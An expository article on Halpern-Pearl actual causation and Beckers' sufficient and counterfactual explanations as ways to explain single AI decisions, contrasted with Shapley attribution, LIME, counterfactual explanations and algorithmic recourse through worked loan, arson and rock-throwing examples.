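# Actual causes as explanations of single AI decisions, compared with feature attribution

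## What an actual cause is, and what other explanations report

An actual cause is a fact that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case, such as the faulty brakes that caused one car crash or the low income that led to one loan refusal. Philosophers and lawyers have long tried to define exactly when a fact counts as an actual cause. The most influential definitions since 2001 come from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who use small systems of equations. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems, now apply these definitions to single AI decisions. The better-known alternatives are feature attribution, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the output, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that would have received a different output.

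A bank can use the records of many applicants to answer the general question of whether income affects loan decisions, but that answer does not settle the singular question of whether one applicant's income caused her refusal. Income may weigh heavily in most decisions, while the software refused her because of an old bankruptcy that rules out a loan at any income. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, draws the same distinction between "smoking causes lung cancer" and the claim that David's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, distinguish the factors that contribute to an outcome from the facts that caused it, and argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want those facts.

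### Causal models, contexts and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with one equation for each, which fixes its value from the values of the others. Suppose a lender's software adds an applicant's income to her savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the total reaches 36. Suppose also that people in her position have savings equal to a fifth of their yearly income. Two lines then describe her case:

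Savings = Income / 5

Loan = 1 if Income + Savings ≥ 36, and 0 otherwise

Income takes its value directly from an outside factor, her job. The values of all such outside factors make up the context, and the equations determine everything else from it. In the context where she earns 25, she has savings of 5, a total of 30 and no loan.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations in force. Setting Income to 30 raises Savings to 6, so the total is 36 and the software approves. Setting Savings to 11 also brings the total to 36, but Income stays at 25 because no equation computes Income from Savings. The equals sign therefore works in only one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Halpern and most others in this literature also exclude feedback loops, so that each context has exactly one solution.

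Interventions make precise the but-for test that courts have long used. An outcome has but-for dependence on a fact if it would have been different had that one fact been different and everything else followed its equations. The applicant's income of 25 and her savings of 5 both pass this test, so both are causes of the refusal, and a case this simple needs no further theory.

### Where the but-for test fails

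In Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone is enough to burn it down. The variables ML1 and ML2 stand for the two matches being dropped and FB for the forest burning, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equation is FB = ML1 ∨ ML2, where ∨ means "or". An intervention that removes the first match leaves FB = ML2, and the forest still burns because the second match was dropped. The same is true if the second match is removed instead, so neither match passes the but-for test, and by that test the fire appears to have no cause. This is called overdetermination, which occurs when two or more factors are each enough for the outcome, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. A loan application with two flaws, each enough for rejection, has the same structure.

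Preemption is a harder case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw fails the but-for test. Yet hardly anyone doubts that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. A definition of actual cause should therefore distinguish between the two throws, whereas the two matches can be called joint causes.

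An equation with only the two throws in it cannot do so, because "the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws" has exactly the form of the two-match fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for what happened between the throws and the shattering. ST and BT stand for the throws, SH and BH for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and BS for "bottle shatters":

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

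In the middle line, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The line makes Billy's rock hit only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit, so the model now includes Suzy's lead over Billy.

### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's first definition, from 2001, tested whether the effect would depend on the cause under changed circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would depend on Suzy's throw. But if Suzy had not thrown, it would depend on Billy's, and the test would count his throw as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a clause to restrict which suppositions count, but a counterexample soon showed that the clause was too weak. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B had fired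 and C had not. Halpern and Pearl repaired the clause in 2005, and others found new counterexamples.

In 2015 Halpern took a simpler course. The test may hold variables at the values they actually had, and may never move them to values they did not have. Under this modified definition, a set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

- AC1: the facts X = x and the outcome are both true in the actual case.
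- AC2: there are alternative values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome fails to occur when an intervention sets X to x′ and holds W at its actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W are called the witness or, in some papers, the contingency. When the witness is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every single fact that passes that test is still a cause. AC3 excludes unnecessary facts from a cause. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire whenever dropping the cigarette did.

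Applied to the rocks, the definition requires a few lines of arithmetic:

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

AC1 holds because Suzy threw and the bottle broke. If we set only ST to 0, the bottle still breaks, because Billy's rock then hits it. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so the test may also hold BH at 0, and with that witness the bottle does not break. AC3 holds because a single fact has no smaller part. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause, and so is her hit, by the same steps. Billy's throw has no witness, because SH is 1 whatever he does, and holding variables at their actual values can only keep it at 1.

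The third row of the table is open to the objection that it contradicts the story, since Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still misses. Halpern's defence is that people argue this way when asked why Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's was not. They answer that her rock hit the bottle and his did not, and the witness holds his miss fixed while the test varies her throw. It is still disputed whether a combination that looks impossible should be allowed to establish causation, and Halpern himself adds to the definition a notion of normality that can exclude some witnesses.

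When either match is enough to start the fire, the modified definition makes the pair the cause and each match only part of a cause. If one match is set to 0 while the other is held at its actual value of 1, the fire still burns, so neither match is a cause by itself. Setting both to 0 prevents the fire. If the fire needs both matches, each is a cause on its own. Albantakis and colleagues, in *What caused what?* (2017), object that this arguably has the logic backwards. They would name the pair as the cause where the fire needs both matches, and one match or the other, without deciding which, where either is enough. The two earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions make each match a cause in both cases. Halpern considers it an advantage of the modified definition that it at least distinguishes the two cases. In practice the choice of word matters little, since parts of causes now serve the purpose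 that causes served under the earlier definitions.

Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern takes a fire with two sources, lightning and a match, and adds variables for whether the fire came about by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. If we hold the two "only" variables at their actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. The lightning is now a cause in its own right, though nothing about the forest has changed. Halpern thinks that someone who includes the mechanism in the model has shown an interest in it, and that the verdict should reflect that interest. Two people with different models can therefore disagree about the cause of one event even if both apply the definition correctly.

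Halpern does not claim to have found the one right definition. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best available test is usefulness. Beckers (2021) proposes a rival definition in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*. Finding actual causes is also difficult in practice because the number of possible witnesses grows steeply with the number of variables.

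### Responsibility

This definition makes causation all or nothing, but people often want degrees. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduced a measure of degree, using an election as an example. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. The paper defines a cause's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Each vote for the winner therefore scores 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. A fact that is not a cause scores 0.

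This measure belonged to the original definition, under which causes are always single facts, as Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*. The modified definition allows a cause to be a pair or larger set of facts, so the measure has to count those facts too. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) take a version from Halpern's 2016 book that does this. Responsibility is 1 divided by the number of facts in the cause plus the number of variables in the witness, with both numbers kept as small as possible. Each of two matches gets 1 if both are necessary, but 1/2 if either is enough, because the cause then contains two facts. Suzy's throw also gets 1/2, because the cause has one fact and the witness has one variable. The landslide voter still gets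 1/6, because any six of the eleven votes form a minimal cause.

The two measures sometimes disagree. The 2004 measure gives Suzy a responsibility of 1 in the model with SH and BH, because it does not count holding BH at its actual value as a change. Her score drops to 1/2 only if we rule out the case in which Billy throws and misses. A responsibility score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

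There is some evidence that the idea matches ordinary judgement. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews experiments in which the Chockler-Halpern measure was a better predictor of how participants divided responsibility within a group than either a plain counterfactual test or a measure of how far each member's performance fell short. He adds that people tend to judge an event a better explanation the more responsible they consider it.

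### Scores, changed inputs and sufficient sets

Feature attribution also ends in numbers, but it arrives at them differently. The best-known method, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the members of a coalition. The features of the input play the part of the members. For a set S of features, the value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have values from a baseline, which may be one reference input or an average over many. With n features in all, and s for the number of features in S, the score of feature i is

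φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Put less formally, one starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and notes how much the output moves when feature i's turn comes. The score is the average of that movement over all possible orders, and the scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

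In the loan example, suppose the output is the total of income and savings, and the baseline is an applicant with 40 and 8. Income then scores −15 and savings −3, which together account for the gap between her total of 30 and the baseline total of 48. Against a baseline applicant with 25 and 11, income scores 0 and savings −6. Her income of 25 and her savings are both but-for causes of the refusal in either comparison. The scores measure how far each feature moved the total from the chosen baseline, so they change with the baseline.

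LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many small random changes to the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to these results, and the results for inputs closest to the original count most. The weights in the simple model serve as the scores.

Counterfactual explanations do without scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced them in 2017 as statements of the form "had your income been £45,000, you would have received the loan", which a lender can supply without disclosing how its software works. To find one, they search for an input x′ that makes the following quantity small:

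λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f is the AI model and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises a wrong output, and the search raises the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The second term is the distance between x′ and x. It adds up the changes to the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies among people, so a change of £1,000 counts for less in a quantity that varies widely. The result describes a nearby case with a better outcome. Reyd and colleagues note that such methods usually look for one changed input, whereas a causal analysis would list every cause, and that these methods have no counterpart to the witness.

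A minimal sufficient set, also called a prime implicant or an abductive explanation, is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. If savings can be any amount, an income of 25 does not guarantee refusal, and the minimal sufficient set contains both the applicant's income and her savings. If the lender counts savings only up to 10, her income alone is sufficient, because the total cannot exceed 35. Whether a set is sufficient therefore depends on the values the other inputs can take.

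The match and rock examples show how these methods differ. In the table, the baseline is that nobody drops a match or throws a rock. The attribution, counterfactual and sufficiency methods use only the function from inputs to output, as they ordinarily do.

| | Two matches, either enough | Two matches, both necessary | Suzy's and Billy's throws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cause | The pair | Each match | Suzy's throw |
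| Shapley scores | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Nearest changed input | Neither match | One match fewer | Neither throw |
| Minimal sufficient sets | Each match | The pair | Each throw |

The Shapley scores are the same throughout. Where either match is enough, the first one switched on adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Where both are necessary, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each match averages 1/2 in both cases. The other two methods distinguish the two fires. Woydt and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations miss both overdetermination and preemption because they use but-for reasoning without a witness. That is too harsh in the case of overdetermination, since a search that can change several inputs at once does find the pair of matches. They are right about preemption, and the point extends to every row below the first. The bottle's breaking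 is the same function of the two throws as the fire is of the two matches when either is enough, so no method that uses only that function can distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's.

### What the causal model describes

The advantage over the other methods in the last column came entirely from the variables SH and BH, which someone had to supply. For an AI decision, the causal model may take its variables from the AI model alone. Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) does this for neural networks that label pictures, using the pixels and one output as variables. The causal model may also include the target system, which is the part of the world that the AI model makes predictions about. In the loan example, that means the applicant's earnings and saving habits.

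The lender's two equations show that the choice of what to model can change the answer. The first equation belongs to the target system, and the second is the software. In a model of the software alone, savings stay at 5 when income changes, so an income of 30 gives a total of 35 and the applicant is still refused. She would have needed an income of 31. With both equations in the model, 30 is enough because her savings rise too. The right figure is 31 if a clerk mistyped her income on the form, and 30 if she wants to know what would have happened had she taken a better-paid job some years ago.

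A model of the software alone usually makes the independence assumption, that no input causally affects another. If it contains only such inputs and one output, a witness makes no difference to the test, because an input held at its actual value would have kept that value anyway. Preemption like that in the rock-throwing story can then appear only if the model includes more variables, from inside the AI system or from the world around it. Anyone who can run the software can check what it does with a changed input. But the claim that people in the applicant's position have savings equal to a fifth of their income is an empirical claim about people, and if it is false, so is the answer of 30.

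## A refused loan: what would have changed the decision

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to do differently, and an explanation that is true of the decision can still be bad advice. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, shows how this happens with a loan example adapted from *Algorithmic Recourse* by Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020). It has three equations, with all amounts in dollars:

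Savings = 0.3 × Income + Deposit

Box = 1 if Savings > 1,000,000, and 0 otherwise

Loan = 1 if Income + 5 × Savings > 225,000, and 0 otherwise

Deposit is the applicant's initial deposit. Box is 1 if she rents a safety deposit box at the bank, as people with high savings do. Income and Deposit take their values from the context. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of these equations. He admits that complete causal models are hard to obtain, but sets that problem aside to compare the explanations themselves.

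### A reliable predictor that makes useless advice

Anyone with a box has savings of over a million, far more than the lender requires. An AI model trained on past applications could therefore learn to predict approval for every applicant with a box, and those predictions would always match the records. But renting a box would not help an applicant with 25,000 in savings get the loan. Setting Box to 1 overrides the equation for Box but does not change Savings, and Box does not appear in the equation for Loan. Boxes and loans are correlated in the records only because high savings lead to both.

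The example assumes that the third equation determines who gets the money and that the AI model only predicts the result. If the lender instead let an AI model that had learned this shortcut make the decision, renting a box would get the applicant the loan without making them any better able to repay it.

### Facts that guarantee a loan

Savings of 45,001 guarantee the loan at any income, because five times that amount is 225,005. Other guarantees hold only under conditions, and Beckers separates three kinds of sufficiency to bring the conditions out. A set of facts X = x is

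- weakly sufficient for an outcome if, in every context, the outcome occurs when an intervention sets X to x and all other variables follow their equations;
- directly sufficient if the outcome occurs whatever values further interventions give to the other variables, which is the idea behind minimal sufficient sets;
- strongly sufficient along a set of variables N if N includes the outcome and X = x is directly sufficient for every variable in N to take one particular value.

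Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency. If no amount can be negative, the loan equations give these results:

| Facts | Weakly sufficient | Strongly sufficient | Directly sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings of 45,001 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 | Yes | Yes, along Savings and Loan | No |
| Income of 95,000 | Yes | No | No |
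| Safety deposit box | No | No | No |

An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. Suppose the lender tells her that her income and deposit suffice for a loan. She concludes that she doesn't need such high savings and spends 20,000. Her total falls to 150,000 and the lender refuses her. Beckers thinks she would be right to be upset, because the guarantee held only as long as nobody interfered with her savings, and the lender never told her that.

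A lender could avoid the problem by offering only direct guarantees, but would then have to withhold many useful ones. Beckers prefers to make the condition part of the explanation. His sufficient explanations consist of the facts X = x and the safeguarded variables N, which people must leave to follow their equations. Here the facts are her income and deposit, and the safeguarded variable is her savings.

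Safeguarding a variable is different from holding it fixed. If her income rises to 60,000, safeguarded savings rise with it to 43,000, but savings held fixed stay at 40,000. To keep them there, she would have to spend the extra money or put it elsewhere.

Strong sufficiency is sometimes stricter than good advice requires. If an applicant earns 95,000 and keeps saving at the usual rate, she saves at least 28,500, so her total is at least 237,500 and she gets the loan. Her income alone still fails the test for strong sufficiency because it does not determine exactly how much she saves. Adding her deposit to the explanation makes it pass, but she could act safely without knowing that figure.

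### Three readings of one refusal

Suppose an applicant has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Her income accounts for 22,500 of the savings, so her deposit was 2,500. Her total is 200,000, and she needs just over 25,000 more. Beckers finds three ways to understand the claim that a higher income would have got her the loan.

A test for direct counterfactual dependence changes her income and holds everything else at its actual value. Each extra dollar of income then adds one dollar to the total, so she would have needed an income of just over 100,000. Counterfactual explanations of the kind Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced use this reading.

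Standard counterfactual dependence means but-for dependence. Each extra dollar of income now adds 30 cents to her savings, which the lender counts five times, so the total rises by $2.50. An income of just over $85,000 is enough to change the decision, because it also raises her savings to just over $28,000.

The most general reading adds a witness, a set of variables held at their actual values, as in Halpern's modified definition. If the witness contains everything except income and the loan, the result is direct dependence, and if it is empty, the result is standard dependence. Naming the witness shows what must stay fixed for each figure to hold. The figure of 100,000 relies on savings staying at 25,000, but the deposit and the box make no difference to it.

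Although 85,000 takes account of how people save, the applicant could misuse this figure just as the earlier applicant misused her guarantee. If she finds a job that pays 86,000 and lets her savings stay at 25,000, her total is 211,000 and the lender refuses her again. She would get no warning of this from an empty witness.

### An explanation with its conditions attached

Beckers' definition of a counterfactual explanation (Definition 12 in the paper) therefore combines two sufficient explanations with different outcomes. The fact X = x, rather than X = x′, explains an outcome relative to some further facts W = w and safeguarded variables N if two conditions hold:

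- X = x and W = w are true in the actual case, and together they are strongly sufficient for the actual outcome along N.
- X = x′ and the same W = w are strongly sufficient for a different outcome along the same N.

For the refused applicant, X is her income, W is her deposit of 2,500, and the safeguarded variable is her savings. With an income of 75,000, her savings come to 25,000 and her total to 200,000, which guarantees refusal. With an income of 86,000, her savings come to 28,300 and her total to 227,500, which guarantees the loan. The lender can tell her that an income of just over 85,000 would have been enough, given her initial deposit and provided her savings still rose with her income.

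The figure of 100,000 fits the same definition, with savings of 25,000 as the further fact and only the outcome to safeguard. Beckers calls an explanation good if no other explanation of the outcome uses only some of its variables. Both versions are good in this sense, because one relies on the deposit and the other on the savings.

Theorem 2 connects this definition to Halpern's. An outcome depends on X = x rather than X = x′ under some witness exactly when the same contrast appears in a good counterfactual explanation. To turn a witness into such an explanation, one adds the actual values of any variables that the context sets directly, such as the deposit, safeguards the remaining variables, and then removes anything unnecessary. The converse is easier to prove because a guarantee that holds in every context also holds in the actual one.

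Definition 12 therefore identifies the same causes as Halpern's modified definition and adds the conditions for acting on them. It is also wrong about the causes wherever Halpern's definition is wrong. Beckers's separate definition of actual cause gives different results when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. If no input affects another, all three readings of the refusal give the same result.

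### From explanation to recourse

Researchers use the term algorithmic recourse for the actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* treats the search for them as a problem of finding the cheapest intervention:

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Let x stand for the applicant's actual features, h for the decision rule, A for a set of interventions, and x_A for the features she would have after them. Computing x_A takes three steps. The first is to work out the deposit of 2,500 from her income and savings. The second is to set her income to a new value, and the third is to recalculate her savings from the new income and the same deposit.

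Karimi and colleagues prove that, among the feasible actions, the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than copying the nearest changed input. They also measured the difference on German credit data. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938, and the decision rule classed him as a risky customer. Copying the nearest changed input required him to wait six years. The causal method required him to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which the paper scores as 42% less effort. Across 50 refused people, copying the nearest changed input took on average 39% more effort than the causal method with one type of AI model and 65% more with another.

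These figures are less impressive than they look, because the proof already rules out a result in the other direction and their sizes depend on a cost formula that divides each change by the range of the feature. The causal equations came from fitting straight lines to the data, and nobody checked whether the applicants' circumstances would have changed as the equations predict.

The predicted decision also depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose the refused applicant's income rises to 80,000 and her family gives her 3,000. If she goes on saving as before, her savings reach 29,500 and her total 227,500, so she gets the loan. A standard intervention would set her savings to 28,000 and cut their link to income. Her total would then be only 220,000, and the method would wrongly predict a refusal. Karimi and colleagues therefore also allow additive interventions, which add an amount to a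 variable without removing its equation.

In the loan example, ignoring the link between income and savings produces advice that is too demanding but still works. Ignoring a link can also produce advice that is not demanding enough to work. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a lender requires income to exceed expenditure by at least 1 unit, and expenditure rises by α for every unit of extra income. An applicant has an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5. Someone who ignored the link would advise her to earn 0.5 more, but she needs to earn 0.5/(1 − α) more, which is 1 unit if α is one half. If α is 1 or above, no rise in income is enough.

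Plečko and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which applies even when the equations are right. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in the original circumstances, but an applicant who follows the advice reapplies later, when other things may have changed. They compare her to a student who retakes an exam with the same ability but after a different amount of sleep. If the refused applicant raises her income to 86,000 but has to pay an unexpected bill of 3,000, her savings are 25,300 and her total is 212,500. She is refused again, even though the explanation of the original refusal was correct.

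The advice can also fail because of how other people react. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose AI model favours job applicants with a lot of activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Rejected applicants can automate that activity without becoming better programmers. If many of them do, the activity stops predicting skill, and a retrained model no longer uses it. The safety deposit box would lose its predictive value in the same way if a lender's AI model counted it in applicants' favour.

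In a simulation with college admissions data, retraining reduced the acceptance rate of people who had followed the advice by nearly 80%, whether the advice came from causal recourse or ordinary counterfactual explanations. The acceptance rate did not fall when the method recommended only actions that improve the applicant's real qualifications. König and colleagues had designed the simulation so that the shortcut was easier than real improvement, so we can't infer much from the size of the drop about how often this happens in practice. Still, the result shows that lasting advice requires knowing which features affect the applicant's ability to repay, as well as how features affect each other. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, make the same distinction between paying debts on time and opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit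 score. They build applicants' expected reactions into the training of the AI model.

### The same refusal in attribution scores

Feature attribution gives a very different picture of the refused applicant. Take as the baseline a successful applicant with an income of 60,000 and savings of 40,000, whose total is 260,000. With the total as the output, the Shapley scores are

Income: 75,000 − 60,000 = +15,000

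Savings: 5 × (25,000 − 40,000) = −75,000

The applicant's income counts in her favour, even though a higher income would have got her the loan. Both are true because the attribution score compares her income with the baseline income, while the counterfactual compares it with a higher income she might have had.

The result is starker if the output is the decision itself, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. Replacing the baseline income with hers never changes the decision, whichever savings figure is used, while replacing the baseline savings with hers always does. Income therefore scores 0 and savings −1, even though the refusal depends on both.

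Each of these answers is useful for a different purpose:

| Answer | What it relies on | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Income just over 100,000 | Savings stay at 25,000 | Checking whether a mistyped income changed the decision |
| Income just over 85,000 | Savings grow with income, from the same deposit | Deciding whether to look for a better-paid job |
| Savings just over 30,000 | Income stays at 75,000 | Deciding whether to borrow from family |
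| Income +15,000, savings −75,000 | A baseline of 60,000 and 40,000 | Seeing how she differs from one successful applicant |

According to Beckers, attribution is appropriate for understanding why an AI model produced an output, for instance in an audit, but guiding action requires causal explanations and therefore a causal model of the target system.

In the refused applicant's case, the attribution scores are a poor guide to action. If she took them as advice, she would leave her income alone and try to raise her savings by 15,000 to reach the baseline, when just over 5,000 would be enough. The scores are even more misleading about the deposit. It scores 0 because the lender's formula does not use it directly, yet a deposit larger by just over 5,000 would also have won her the loan.

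His case for attribution as a way to understand the AI model is weaker. If a lender's AI model computes this formula, an auditor who sees a score of 0 for income may conclude that the output did not depend on income. The auditor could find that it did by changing income to just over 100,000, without knowing anything about how people save. Beckers partly allows for this, since he also considers direct counterfactual dependence suitable for explaining an AI model.

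A better division would therefore separate questions about the AI model from questions about the target system, and both kinds can have causal answers. The doctoral thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* divides methods in roughly this way, calling explanations "internally causal" if they concern the effect of input features on the output and "externally causal" if they concern the effect of real-world concepts. Attribution would keep the narrower task of accounting for the difference between one output and a chosen baseline.

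### Do changed inputs already reveal causes?

This distinction also helps with a dispute about counterfactual explanations. In *Counterfactuals and causability in explainable artificial intelligence*, Chou and colleagues (2022) reviewed the main algorithms for producing these explanations and found that the algorithms were not based on a formal theory of causation. The researchers concluded that the explanations can reflect spurious correlations and cannot give people causal understanding.

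The philosopher Sam Baron replied in 2023 using the account of causation that Judea Pearl and James Woodward developed. Under Woodward's definition, one variable is a direct cause of another, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on the first changes the second while the rest of the set stays fixed. Baron applies this to the inputs of the AI model. Raising the refused applicant's savings to just over 30,000 changes the output while her income stays the same, so her savings are a cause. When several features change together, Baron groups them into a single variable and calls each feature part of a cause. Every changed input that alters the output therefore contains some causal information. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) similarly notes that counterfactual explanations are always true of the AI model, because they use its actual predictions.

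The two sides are largely talking about different systems. Suppose again that an AI model has learned to approve anyone with a safety deposit box. "With a box, you would have been approved" then describes a real cause of the model's output, even though the link between having a box and being able to repay a loan is a spurious correlation. Baron restricts his claim to the AI model, and there he has the better argument.

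But his grouping of features is too broad. Suppose the lender uses the original formula, and a changed input raises the applicant's savings to 31,000 and also gives her a box. Changing both alters the decision, so the box counts as part of a cause although it has no effect on the decision. Halpern's minimality condition, AC3, would exclude it. A search for the nearest changed input would usually leave out changes that have no effect too, but a method that looks for typical or varied examples might not.

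Baron agrees with the critics that counterfactual explanations can be incomplete. For the refused applicant, the search in *Algorithmic Recourse* changed her savings to 30,000 and left her income the same. Someone who relied on that answer to identify the causes would miss that her income was also one. Baron points out that a dishonest lender could also choose a distance measure that treats any change of race as very large, so that race never appears in an explanation.

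Restricting explanations to features that people can change can have the same effect, even when well meant. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a lender that tells a rejected applicant that his employment contract is too short. But the system, trained on biased records, would have rejected him anyway because of his ethnicity. McDonnell recommends asking why he was rejected rather than accepted. The contract cannot be the whole answer, because a longer one would not have led to acceptance. Methods designed to give practical advice usually have this restriction, so they would not mention his ethnicity.

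Baron proposes giving people two lists, one with every cause of the AI model's output and one with practical changes. The complete list would help someone decide whether to contest a decision, even if it contained nothing she could act on. Producing it may take a lot of computation. An AI model with 20 input features has more than a million possible groups of features to check, even without counting the values each feature could take, and Baron leaves open whether this is feasible.

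## A loan granted for more than one reason: Beckers' definition of actual cause

The refused applicant was a simple case, because a higher income alone would have changed the decision. Beckers also considers an applicant with an income of 250,000 and an initial deposit of 50,000. By the same equations, her savings are 0.3 × 250,000 + 50,000 = 125,000. Her total is 250,000 + 5 × 125,000 = 875,000, nearly four times the 225,000 it must exceed, so the lender approves her.

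If she had earned nothing, her deposit would still have left her with savings of 50,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough. If we also hold her savings at 125,000, the total is 625,000. No change to her income alone would have lost her the loan, whether or not we hold her savings fixed as a witness, so there is no counterfactual explanation in terms of income. Yet her income of 250,000 exceeds the required 225,000 by itself, and it would be odd to tell her that it had nothing to do with the approval.

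### Causes that cannot be replaced

Beckers' definition of actual cause starts from the sufficient explanations described in the last section, each of which pairs facts with safeguarded variables. Such an explanation is good if its facts are true of the actual case and no other true explanation of the outcome uses only some of its variables. The applicant's income is a good sufficient explanation on its own. It guarantees the loan whatever her savings are, so only the decision has to be safeguarded.

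Beckers then gives two definitions that identify causes from good explanations. They start from an explanation that consists of X = x, possibly some further facts W = w, and the safeguarded variables N.

- Definition 14: a contrasting value x′ can replace x if X = x′ and the same W = w also guarantee the outcome, with no safeguarded variables outside N.
- Definition 15: X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of the outcome if X = x is part of a good sufficient explanation in which x′ cannot replace x.

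To test her income against 200,000, we replace 250,000 with 200,000 in the explanation and check whether it still guarantees the loan. It doesn't, because if she had no savings, her total would be only 200,000. Her income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 is therefore an actual cause of the approval. An income of 230,000 would still guarantee the loan, so her income of 250,000 rather than 230,000 is not a cause.

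Definition 15 requires the contrasting value to make the explanation worse, but the outcome need not change. On 200,000 she would have had savings of 110,000 and would easily have got the loan. Beckers argues that it is still useful to know that the explanation would be worse. Suppose the applicant is thinking of changing jobs and spending her savings before she applies. She can spend everything if she earns 250,000, but has to keep just over 5,000 if she earns 200,000. An actual cause in this sense identifies changes that would remove a guarantee she now has, whereas a counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would have lost her the loan.

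Her savings pass the same test. Savings of 125,000 guarantee the loan at any income and savings of 40,000 do not, so having 125,000 rather than 40,000 is also an actual cause. Knowing this would help her if she were thinking of giving up work altogether, because she would still get the loan as long as her savings stayed above 45,000.

The deposit does not count as a cause, which is harder to defend. If her savings follow their equation, a deposit of 50,000 guarantees savings of at least 50,000, which is enough for the loan. But the deposit alone is not strongly sufficient, because it does not determine exactly how much she saves. Adding her income determines the amount, but income is sufficient without the deposit, so the deposit is redundant. If the lender asked only whether savings exceed 45,000, and the model included only the answer, the deposit would determine that answer and count as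 a cause. Whether the deposit counts therefore depends on how finely the model represents savings.

Beckers also defines two narrower notions. A direct cause is part of a good explanation in which only the outcome has to be safeguarded. The applicant's income and savings are both direct causes. An optimal cause is one that no other value could replace. Her income is not optimal, since any other income above 225,000, such as 230,000, would do as well. Optimal causes are more natural for yes-or-no variables, which have only one other value to test.

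### Why being sufficient is not enough

It would be simpler to count every part of a good sufficient explanation as a cause, without testing replacements. Beckers shows what goes wrong with an example about a fire. A short circuit starts a fire in an office building (F = 1), the flames set off the sprinklers (S = 1), and the sprinklers put out the fire before the building burns down (B = 0). The equations are

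S = F

B = F ∧ ¬S

The fire guarantees that the building survives, provided nobody interferes with the sprinklers. This is a good sufficient explanation because the condition about the sprinklers cannot be dropped, since the fire would destroy the building if they were disabled. If every part of such an explanation were a cause, the fire would have caused the building to survive, and anyone who used causes to decide how to act would start fires to protect buildings.

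The replacement test prevents this. The absence of a fire also guarantees that the building survives, even if the sprinklers are broken. F = 0 can therefore replace F = 1, so the fire is not an actual cause. The sprinklers going off is an actual cause, since S = 1 guarantees survival and S = 0 does not. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result for both.

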